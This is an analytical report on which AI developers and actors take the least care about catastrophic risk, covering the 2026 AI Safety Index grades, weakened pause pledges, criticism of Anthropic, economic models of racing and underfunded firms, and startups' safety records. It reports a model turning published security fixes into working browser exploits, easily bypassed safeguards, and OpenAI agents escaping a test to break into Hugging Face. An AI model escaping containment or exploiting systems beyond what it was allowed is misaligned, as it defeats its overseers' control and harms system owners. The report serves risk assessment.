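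The threshold may not stay fixed, however, because defenders can use the delay to repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If the software's owners repair a flaw before attackers have a model that could find it, that model will be less dangerous than it would have been five months earlier. This is why UK AISI describes the delay as preparation time.

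Whether preparation succeeds depends on how long repairs take. If a hospital needs a year to update its computers, a warning of four to seven months will not be enough. A repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing per release, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, and a victim had only to load a web page. Mozilla could narrow this gap by sending out fixes sooner. The experiment shows that defenders need to get fixes to users quickly as well as find flaws first.

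A head start probably helps even less against disease, since people have to be vaccinated one at a time. The argument that trailing actors are harmless is therefore reasonable for hacking but weak for biology.

### The argument from incompetence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would end in catastrophe, say that cutting corners often helps a company compete. They make this point in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. They are rejecting the idea that the least careful actors may also be the least able, because a company that ignores warnings and skips tests might build bad models, lose its best staff and fall too far behind to matter.

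Yudkowsky and Soares's main examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew of flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies paid heavily but are still giants in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Elon Musk's company xAI, which won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 while a version of its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

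The examples show that a reckless company can be competent, but not that this is common. Volkswagen and Boeing were very large long before these scandals, so their size may have let them survive recklessness that would have ruined a smaller firm. Manufacturers that cut corners and went bankrupt are also much harder to remember. And cheating on an emissions test is different from getting a new and poorly understood technology to work, where a sloppy experiment can waste millions of dollars.

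A company can be meticulous about performance and still neglect catastrophic risk, though, because different people may handle each and customers mostly pay for performance. Z.ai is a better test of the argument than either manufacturer. It released the most capable open-weight hacking model of its time with safeguards that simple tricks could defeat. Z.ai is clearly not incompetent, but it trailed the leaders by several months, and defenders used that time. xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, so its embarrassments have not stopped it from getting the resources a frontier developer needs.

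Incompetent individuals and small groups cannot train a frontier model or steal one by most methods, but they can still download one. They may then fail at tasks the model cannot do for them, such as gaining initial access to a network or handling a dangerous pathogen, though each generation of models does more of the work. Incompetence also increases the risk of losing control of a model, because someone who does not understand an autonomous agent is more likely to give it too much access and less likely to notice when it misbehaves.

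### Which routes are open to whom

The table below gives a rough judgement for each kind of actor, assuming that the dangerous model is closed at first and an open-weight equivalent follows. The entries under "Download" are nearly identical, so one developer's decision to publish can matter more than all the differences in money and skill between the other actors.

| Actor | Train | Download | Rent | Steal or copy |
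|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups short of money | Smaller models now; a past frontier model after a wait | Yes, and can train it further | Yes | Copying is feasible; theft is unlikely |
| Founders who reject caution | Depends on their investors | Yes, and can train it further | Yes | Copying is feasible; theft is unlikely |
| Large firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, but seldom need to | Yes | Copying is feasible but less necessary |
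| Hobbyists | Not for many years | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Only if someone else leaks the weights |
| People who set agents loose | Not for many years | Yes | Yes, until the provider notices | Only if someone else leaks the weights |
| Criminal groups | Possible for rich groups after a wait, but seldom worthwhile | Yes | Yes, if they hide their purpose | Theft is possible for the most skilled |
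| Apocalyptic movements | Only a rich one, after a wait | Yes | Yes, if they hide their purpose | Possible with a sympathetic insider or a leak |

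## How outsiders rate developers' caution

Several outside groups grade large AI developers on how careful they are, based on the public record of their safety frameworks, test results and company policies. One of the broadest ratings is the AI Safety Index, published since 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Most people who could download or steal a dangerous model leave no public record of how careful they are.

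The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model capability and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications. The rest came from news reports, standard safety tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

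- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms (9): how the models do on safety tests, and what harm they have already done.
- Safety frameworks (4): how good the company's published rules are.
- Existential safety (4): how prepared the company is for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): whether the company's structure puts safety before profit, and whether staff can safely raise concerns.
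- Information sharing (10): how open the company is with governments and the public.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They used absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A company's plans for controlling superhuman AI therefore count as much as its openness with the public. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

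### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
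| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | F | No |

This was still the latest edition on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December 2026.

The letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If one of four experts grading a domain lowered a company's grade by a full letter, its overall score would fall by about 0.04, so the changes for Anthropic and OpenAI may mean nothing. The falls of more than half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are too large for one reviewer's change of mind to explain. But the measure also changed a little, because two of the December reviewers left the panel, one new reviewer joined, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

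No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the domain that bears most directly on catastrophe. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked higher only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more. The other six companies all got an F, so their grades in this domain don't show which of them is the least careful.

The reviewers also found serious gaps in the leaders' testing. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index assessed. Such a trial measures how much further people get with a model than without it, for instance in planning a biological attack. Almost no company had let a truly independent body review its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers.

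### The weakened pledges to pause

The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their own models become too dangerous, whatever their rivals do. Anthropic did so in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its pledge.

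There is a reasonable argument for making a pause conditional on what competitors do, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every company is allowed to relax its rules when a competitor does, the least careful competitor can lower the standard for all of them, even if its own models are too weak to be dangerous. One of the institute's reviewers raised much the same objection and warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

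By the time the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of them offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Such a promise is weaker evidence of caution than a promise to stop alone, because it would put a company at little disadvantage if its competitors had to stop too.

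Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it. Russell goes further and writes that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The reviewers describe frameworks that leave that option open, which falls short of planning to use it.

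The grades barely reflect the retreat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. Seven months later Anthropic had risen to B- and Meta to C-, although one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other features of Anthropic's framework impressed the panel, including its detailed definitions and risk tiers and its provision for outside review, so a company can apparently improve its grade by writing a more thorough document even if it promises less.

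### Other ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It scores how well each company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI's 2025 ratings placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's ratings placed Google DeepMind third and Meta sixth.

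The difference in scope does not fully explain this. The institute borrows SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain, and its reviewers preferred Google DeepMind there too, by C+ to D+. Companies revise their frameworks often, so some of the disagreement may come from timing. The rest presumably reflects judgment, since two groups of experts can rank similar documents differently even when they ask the same questions.

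Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data and computing power. In the first edition, in October 2023, Meta ranked first with 54 points out of 100, while Anthropic scored 36. Their positions on safety are almost the reverse. Meta scored higher partly because it had published the weights of its model, Llama 2, while Anthropic had kept its own closed. Publishing weights is about as transparent as a developer can be, but it can't be undone. The 2023 scores are too old to describe either company today, but they show that a transparent developer is not necessarily cautious.

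AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophe, so of these ratings it bears most directly on who is least careful. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in the existential safety domain of its own rating. Because the ratings share material, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

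Outsiders can also rate developers by attacking their models. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI announced a public ranking of frontier models' safeguards and reported a hundredfold gap between them (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A test like this doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. But it covers only one kind of precaution, and it can't show whether the company would hold back a dangerous model or notice that its own agents had escaped.

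### Disclosure

The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 also got the four lowest scores. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. In the December edition, the three companies that did not answer, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, also ranked lowest of the eight. Meta answered the 2026 survey and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

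Answering the survey may raise a company's score by giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies with little to show may also prefer not to answer. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Other factors clearly matter too, since DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score still fell by 0.55 points between the two.

How much companies disclose seems to affect the middle of the ranking more than the ends. Averaging the five letter grades other than information sharing leaves the order the same, except that Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01. On current harms alone, where reviewers rely more on outside tests and reported incidents, the top three still lead and xAI and Mistral still fail, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both C-) overtake Meta (D-).

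Outside raters cannot see some precautions. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the institute does not grade that spending, although it may determine whether a thief can steal a dangerous model.

### The institute's outlook

The institute chose the indicators and the reviewers, and both reflect its concern about extreme risks. Companies can gain credit if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, or if they endorse an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company whose leaders sincerely doubt the danger may therefore lose marks for that belief, even though holding it is not a careless act. This is defensible in a rating of caution, since people who see no danger have little reason to guard against it.

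Critics with other priorities would grade differently. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, argues in its *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm present systems do. But removing the existential safety domain changes the developers' ranking no more than removing the information sharing domain does. The grading institute's outlook probably affects how low the grades are more than which developer ranks first.

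### Policy and conduct

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. OpenAI provides an example. The institute put it first for risk assessment, partly because it ran the broadest set of tests. In the same month that the index appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from one such test and broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers had credited the range of OpenAI's testing, but whether the tests were properly contained was a separate matter. They had noticed a related weakness, that outside testing finished only after OpenAI's staff had already been using a model widely.

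Companies can also rewrite their policies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its caution. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale although its framework did not require this, and it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. That refusal concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence of caution about catastrophic risk. Such decisions are also too rare to be used to rank nine companies.

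### Who goes unrated

The index leaves out MiniMax and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in July. The institute chooses companies from a leaderboard, which would not include a developer that never releases its models. No one grades the firms that rent out other developers' open-weight models, the hobbyists who alter them, or the criminals who use them. Mistral ranks last among nine large companies that publish at least something about themselves, which does not show that it is the least careful actor in the world.

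### The dispute over Anthropic

A coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, was "not a safe AI company". The statement came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism.

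The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center also objects that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The last charge seems to conflict with the institute's December finding that Anthropic had been relatively supportive of such legislation compared with other US companies. Both could be true if Anthropic supported some bills and tried to weaken others.

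The signers also include the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, its president, Anthony Aguirre, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers. Their signatures are consistent with the index, because the most careful of nine companies may still not be careful enough, and a D+ for existential safety is a poor grade. In the preamble, the signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. The statement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic takes less care than its rivals.

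The accusation is closer to recklessness than carelessness, because Anthropic's leaders openly acknowledge the danger. Whether they are reckless depends on their justification. Nate Soares, who also signed, describes this justification in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res). AI companies' leaders say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that makes building superintelligence right, but argues that anyone who relies on this argument must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

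Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, and cited the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had weakened in February. The index supports the claim about Anthropic's standing in the industry, but being better than its rivals does not answer critics who think the whole industry is taking too much risk.

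The grades leave out how powerful a company's models are, so a company with a good grade can still pose a high risk. A company with an F whose models cannot cause a catastrophe is currently less dangerous than one with a C+ whose models can.

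## Why a company short of money may take less care

A company short of money may neglect safety even if its managers value safety as much as a rich company's managers do, because a company's finances affect how much it gains from being careful. Economists have several explanations for this, most of them older than modern AI.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A company that harms other people can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call defendants "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the damages they owe, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount whether an accident did $30,000 or $100,000 of damage, so they have no more reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one.

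Suppose an AI company's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $20 million of safety work would halve that chance. The work would save society $50 million in expectation, well over what it costs. But a company worth $50 million can lose only that much, so the work would save it just $250,000. If the threat of damages were its only reason to be careful, it would skip the work. A company would need to be worth at least $4 billion for the work to pay for itself. Likewise, in Shavell's model the poorest companies take no care, and above a certain level of wealth, care increases with assets.

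These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts required the $20 million of safety work, a company that did it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, and the work would pay for itself if the company were worth $2 billion. Shavell finds that the problem is generally milder under negligence for this reason. But courts have to know how much care to require, and there is no settled standard of care for dangerous AI.

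Limited assets can also make a company more willing to start a dangerous project. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, an AI company might release a model that would be too dangerous even with every available precaution.

### Gambling to survive

Suppose a company owes $50 million and will close if it cannot repay. A safe plan would bring in $40 million, all of which would go to the lenders. A risky plan would have a 20% chance of bringing in $200 million and would otherwise bring in nothing. If it worked, the owners would keep $150 million, so the plan is worth $30 million to them on average. Both plans bring in $40 million on average, but the risky one reduces the lenders' expected repayment from $40 million to $10 million.

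The owners would even prefer a much worse gamble, such as a 1% chance of $200 million. That gamble is worth only $2 million on average, but $1.5 million of that goes to the owners, who get nothing from the safe plan. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". An AI startup might gamble by releasing an untested model because its money will run out before the tests finish. If the model causes a disaster, the owners lose a company that was about to fail anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters to them.

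Startups mostly sell shares instead of borrowing, so they have less borrowed money to gamble with. However, their investors often have the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything, which puts the founders in much the same position as the owners in the example.

Companies in financial trouble do not always take more risks. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a banking crisis. They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both its shareholders' funds relative to its assets and its ability to absorb losses. Over the following year, distressed banks typically raised their shareholders' funds relative to assets by 0.8 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.55 in the later one. The banks also slowed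 their lending, cut dividends and became less risky.

Bank regulators may have prevented gambling, but Ben-David and colleagues think other forces must matter too, because the banks behaved similarly in both periods even though the rules changed greatly. They mention managers' reputations and the fear that depositors will withdraw their money. They also cite research that did find gambling, for instance by Icelandic banks after the financial turmoil of August 2007. A minority of companies may gamble even if the average one does not, and that is enough to cause a catastrophe if a single AI release can do so.

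### Racing

A company may also take less care because it fears that a rival will win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

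The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other and what they know. Suppose each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and knows only its own capability. With n teams, a team of capability x then chooses a safety level of x/n, or complete safety if x is at least n. If there are two teams, one with a capability of 2 or more takes every precaution, while one with a capability of 0.5 would run a 75% risk of disaster if it won. The model leaves out money, but money buys chips and staff, so a poor company is more likely to be the weak team.

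The more capable team always wins, though, so a disaster is possible only if both teams are weak, and the overall chance of one is about 8%. When µ is 1, cutting corners matters much more relative to skill, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its own AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted AI. Once one player has loosened its restrictions, a more careful player gains no safety by keeping its own tighter and becomes less likely to win, so it loosens them to match.

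In any stable outcome of the model, all players therefore have the same restrictions, even if they value winning very differently. Only the most reckless player's preferences affect how tight those restrictions can be. In Polborn's numerical example, this player considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. With two players, the chance of catastrophe is at least 6.7% if an AI that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, and at least 42% if it wins 95% of the time.

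If Polborn is right, how careful a company is depends on its rivals. A careful company with a reckless rival would behave exactly like the rival, though it would have no reason to take the risk if it had no competitors. Its behaviour would therefore reveal little about what its leaders want. The most reckless actor already matters because a single failure may be enough for disaster, and it would matter even more if its preferences determined how everyone else behaved. The leading developers have retreated from promises to pause unilaterally, which fits this prediction, but the large differences between companies' safety grades do not.

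The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If making an AI more powerful also takes money, Polborn finds that players who care much less about winning may remain more careful. The second is that every AI becomes dangerous at the same point, so a careful player adds no risk by copying a reckless one. If companies' systems can fail independently, staying careful still reduces the total risk, which gives a company a reason not to copy its rival.

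The two models also differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually do, because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win a crowded race. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can kill everyone whether or not it would have won, and a small advantage is less likely to defeat many rivals than one. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, and with five the 42% falls to 32%. Polborn's comparison leaves out the independent mistakes that more companies would make, so it is weak evidence that many startups would be safer than two large companies.

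### Evidence from other industries

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether companies short of money cause more of them, but accidents at airlines, mines and factories are common enough to study. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profit margins in the previous year. It allowed for differences such as flight length, experience and flying in Alaska, where accidents were much more common. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

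To check whether good managers simply achieve both profits and safety, Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The relationship between profits and safety was stronger in this comparison, which suggests that money matters in its own right. It seemed strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest.

A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. According to BYU, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were least safe when they were close to their profit targets, perhaps because small savings on safety could decide whether they hit them. If AI companies behave the same way, one that is just short of a funding milestone may be more dangerous than one close to collapse.

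The largest of these studies, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), examined injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries had no such relationship with debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt.

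Cohn and Wardlaw admit this is not strong evidence of cause and effect, so they also examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, the 2007–2008 credit crisis hurt companies with debts falling due, and swings in oil prices changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. The results suggest that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test covered only 19 affected companies, but all three tests gave broadly similar results.

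Other research partly conflicts with this. *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) studied 13 US industries from 1972 to 1987. Among companies with the lowest profit margins, workplaces were safer where margins were higher, as expected. But when margins were fairly low, companies with more debt were also safer. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that the study measured violations found by inspectors, which could miss ways of saving money that injure workers without breaking a rule.

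Companies can also take less care when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that US metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules when the price of their metal rose. Stopping work for safety costs a mine more when each tonne is worth more. Price changes that brought in extra cash without making stoppages more expensive made the mines safer. A rich AI company in a boom could therefore be under as much pressure to hurry as a poor one.

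Texas provides the most direct test of the judgment-proof problem. In 2001, the state began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially after the change. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry.

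Most of the evidence therefore suggests that a shortage of money makes companies less safe, but the measured effects in airlines and workplaces are modest. In the earlier example of ten developers, the careless one was a hundred times as likely as any of the others to cause a catastrophe. A 10% increase would only raise a careful developer's risk from 0.1% to 0.11%. The effect could be larger in AI, where companies have less experience of accidents and regulators impose fewer precautions, but financial pressure alone probably doesn't make one company a hundred times as dangerous as another.

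### Whether the argument extends to extinction

The threat of a lawsuit gives neither a startup nor a trillion-dollar company a financial reason to prevent human extinction, because no company could pay for the damage and no court would be left to order it to. Wealth may still help indirectly. A rich company has reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster because it would have to pay for it, and some of the same precautions, such as better testing, may also prevent a worse disaster.

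The owners would die too, so they have a reason to be careful regardless of their wealth. But people regularly accept small risks of death for higher pay. Polborn uses $10 million as an example of the value of a life implied by such choices. At that value, reducing an owner's chance of dying by half a percentage point is worth $50,000 to the owner, far less than the $20 million the safety work would cost. Many owners would also care about their families and everybody else, but self-interest alone may give them little reason to pay for the work.

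The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of America's wartime atomic bomb project, faced a similar choice. In 1942, he learned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere, and at first he thought it would be better to accept a Nazi victory than to take any chance of that. He later decided to stop only if the chance was above about three in a million, and the project continued after calculations put the chance slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory.

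Small companies cannot afford the largest training runs, and a company far behind the leaders gains little by skipping a few weeks of tests. This is a good reason to worry less about startups in a race to build the first dangerous model. But a startup could do irreversible harm without catching up, by building on someone else's open-weight model and publishing the result.

Customers, staff, insurers and investors may also give a company reason to take care. Rose notes that a safer airline may be able to charge passengers more, pay its staff less and get cheaper insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation increase in injuries was associated with a 6.1% fall in a company's value. But this only works if outsiders can tell which companies are safe. An AI company's customers can notice when its model gives bad answers, but they can't easily judge whether the model could help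 someone start a pandemic, and most of the victims would not be customers.

A company that could never pay the full damages has little reason to buy full insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it. When they can't, a fully insured company has even less to lose from an accident than it would without insurance. Texas insurers could look at a driller's safety record, but no AI company has a record of catastrophes that an insurer could use to set a price.

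Investors may want the company to hurry. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous when companies broke the conditions of their loans, because lenders gained more control and pressed them to cut costs. Making investors liable for disasters could change their advice, since they often have much more to lose than the startup. Governments can also require precautions, which works even when a company has no assets. But they have to know which precautions to require, and they have to apply the rules to small companies, which some AI laws exempt.

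## What AI startups have done about safety

The record of 2025 and 2026 only partly supports the idea that AI companies neglect safety mainly for lack of money. If that were the main reason, startups would take less care than rich companies, and would take more as they grew richer. Mistral and its Chinese competitors have disclosed little about how they guard against catastrophe, but so has Alibaba, which has plenty of money. A few startups with much less money have published safety frameworks.

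### Mistral

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that US investors own less than 30% of the company and that Mistral would have preferred European money but couldn't find enough.

Mistral has far fewer chips. It trained its latest large model, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia processors, which have at most about 1% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Large 4 is still about as good as the best Chinese open-weight models. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did about as well, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

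Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026. It had also reported no tests of whether Large 3, its flagship model at the time, could hack, speed up AI research, scheme against its developer or manipulate people. The Future of Life Institute counted technical research papers published since 2023 that could help avert large-scale risks, and found 46 from Anthropic and none from Mistral.

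The cost of testing cannot fully explain this, because Mistral runs some of the same tests as its richer competitors. Anthropic and xAI have reported their models' scores on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, as evidence of how dangerous the models are. Mistral announced that Large 4 had solved 93% of the exercises, but it presented the result as a selling point.

Mistral took some care in releasing Large 4. It first offered the model through its own servers, on October 6, 2026. Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities then had about three weeks to probe it for weaknesses before Mistral published the weights. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%. The published model was therefore considerably more capable than the one the testers had started with.

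Mistral reports that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral competes with the developers of the other models, and the figures come from public sets of test questions, which developers can train their models to refuse. The figures are also a poor measure of how well a model resists determined misuse, since GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to get past.

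Mensch doubts that the extreme risks are real. The Future of Life Institute quotes him calling warnings about them "distraction tactics", and he argues that some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. In 2024 he said there was little scientific evidence for such risks, including the risk that language models could help make biological weapons. He worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. Mistral does publish commitments on undisputed harms, such as promises to combat child sexual abuse material throughout its systems and to accept users' reports of it.

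### Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Moonshot became much richer within a few months, so it offers a rough test of whether money makes a startup more careful. It had $1.4 billion in cash at the start of the year, according to Provenance Brief's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* (2026). In May it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). In July it launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights within eleven days, which left outsiders less time to test the model than Mistral later allowed for Large 4. The money evidently did not make Moonshot slow down, but one company is weak evidence, and new investors may have wanted quick results.

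All three Chinese companies charge much less than Anthropic. Fortune reports prices per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) of $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to sell about 57 times as many output tokens as Anthropic to take in the same amount. Part of the difference reflects lower running costs, but lower prices probably also leave less money for safety staff.

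The Chinese companies are also short of chips because the US restricts exports of the best ones, though the size of the shortage is disputed. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Fable. If the second accusation is true, Moonshot copied some of Fable's abilities without having to copy the safeguards its developer had spent months on.

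A shortage of chips could discourage testing, since processors used for tests can't be used for training at the same time. But some tests cost very little. At UK AISI's prices, ten attempts at its simulated network attack would cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $460 with GLM-5.2. Building such a simulation takes more money and expertise, but public alternatives exist. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for an earlier model, GLM-5, on one of them, CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in real software. The Future of Life Institute noted that this test was not part of any risk assessment. DeepSeek had reported no hacking tests for V4.

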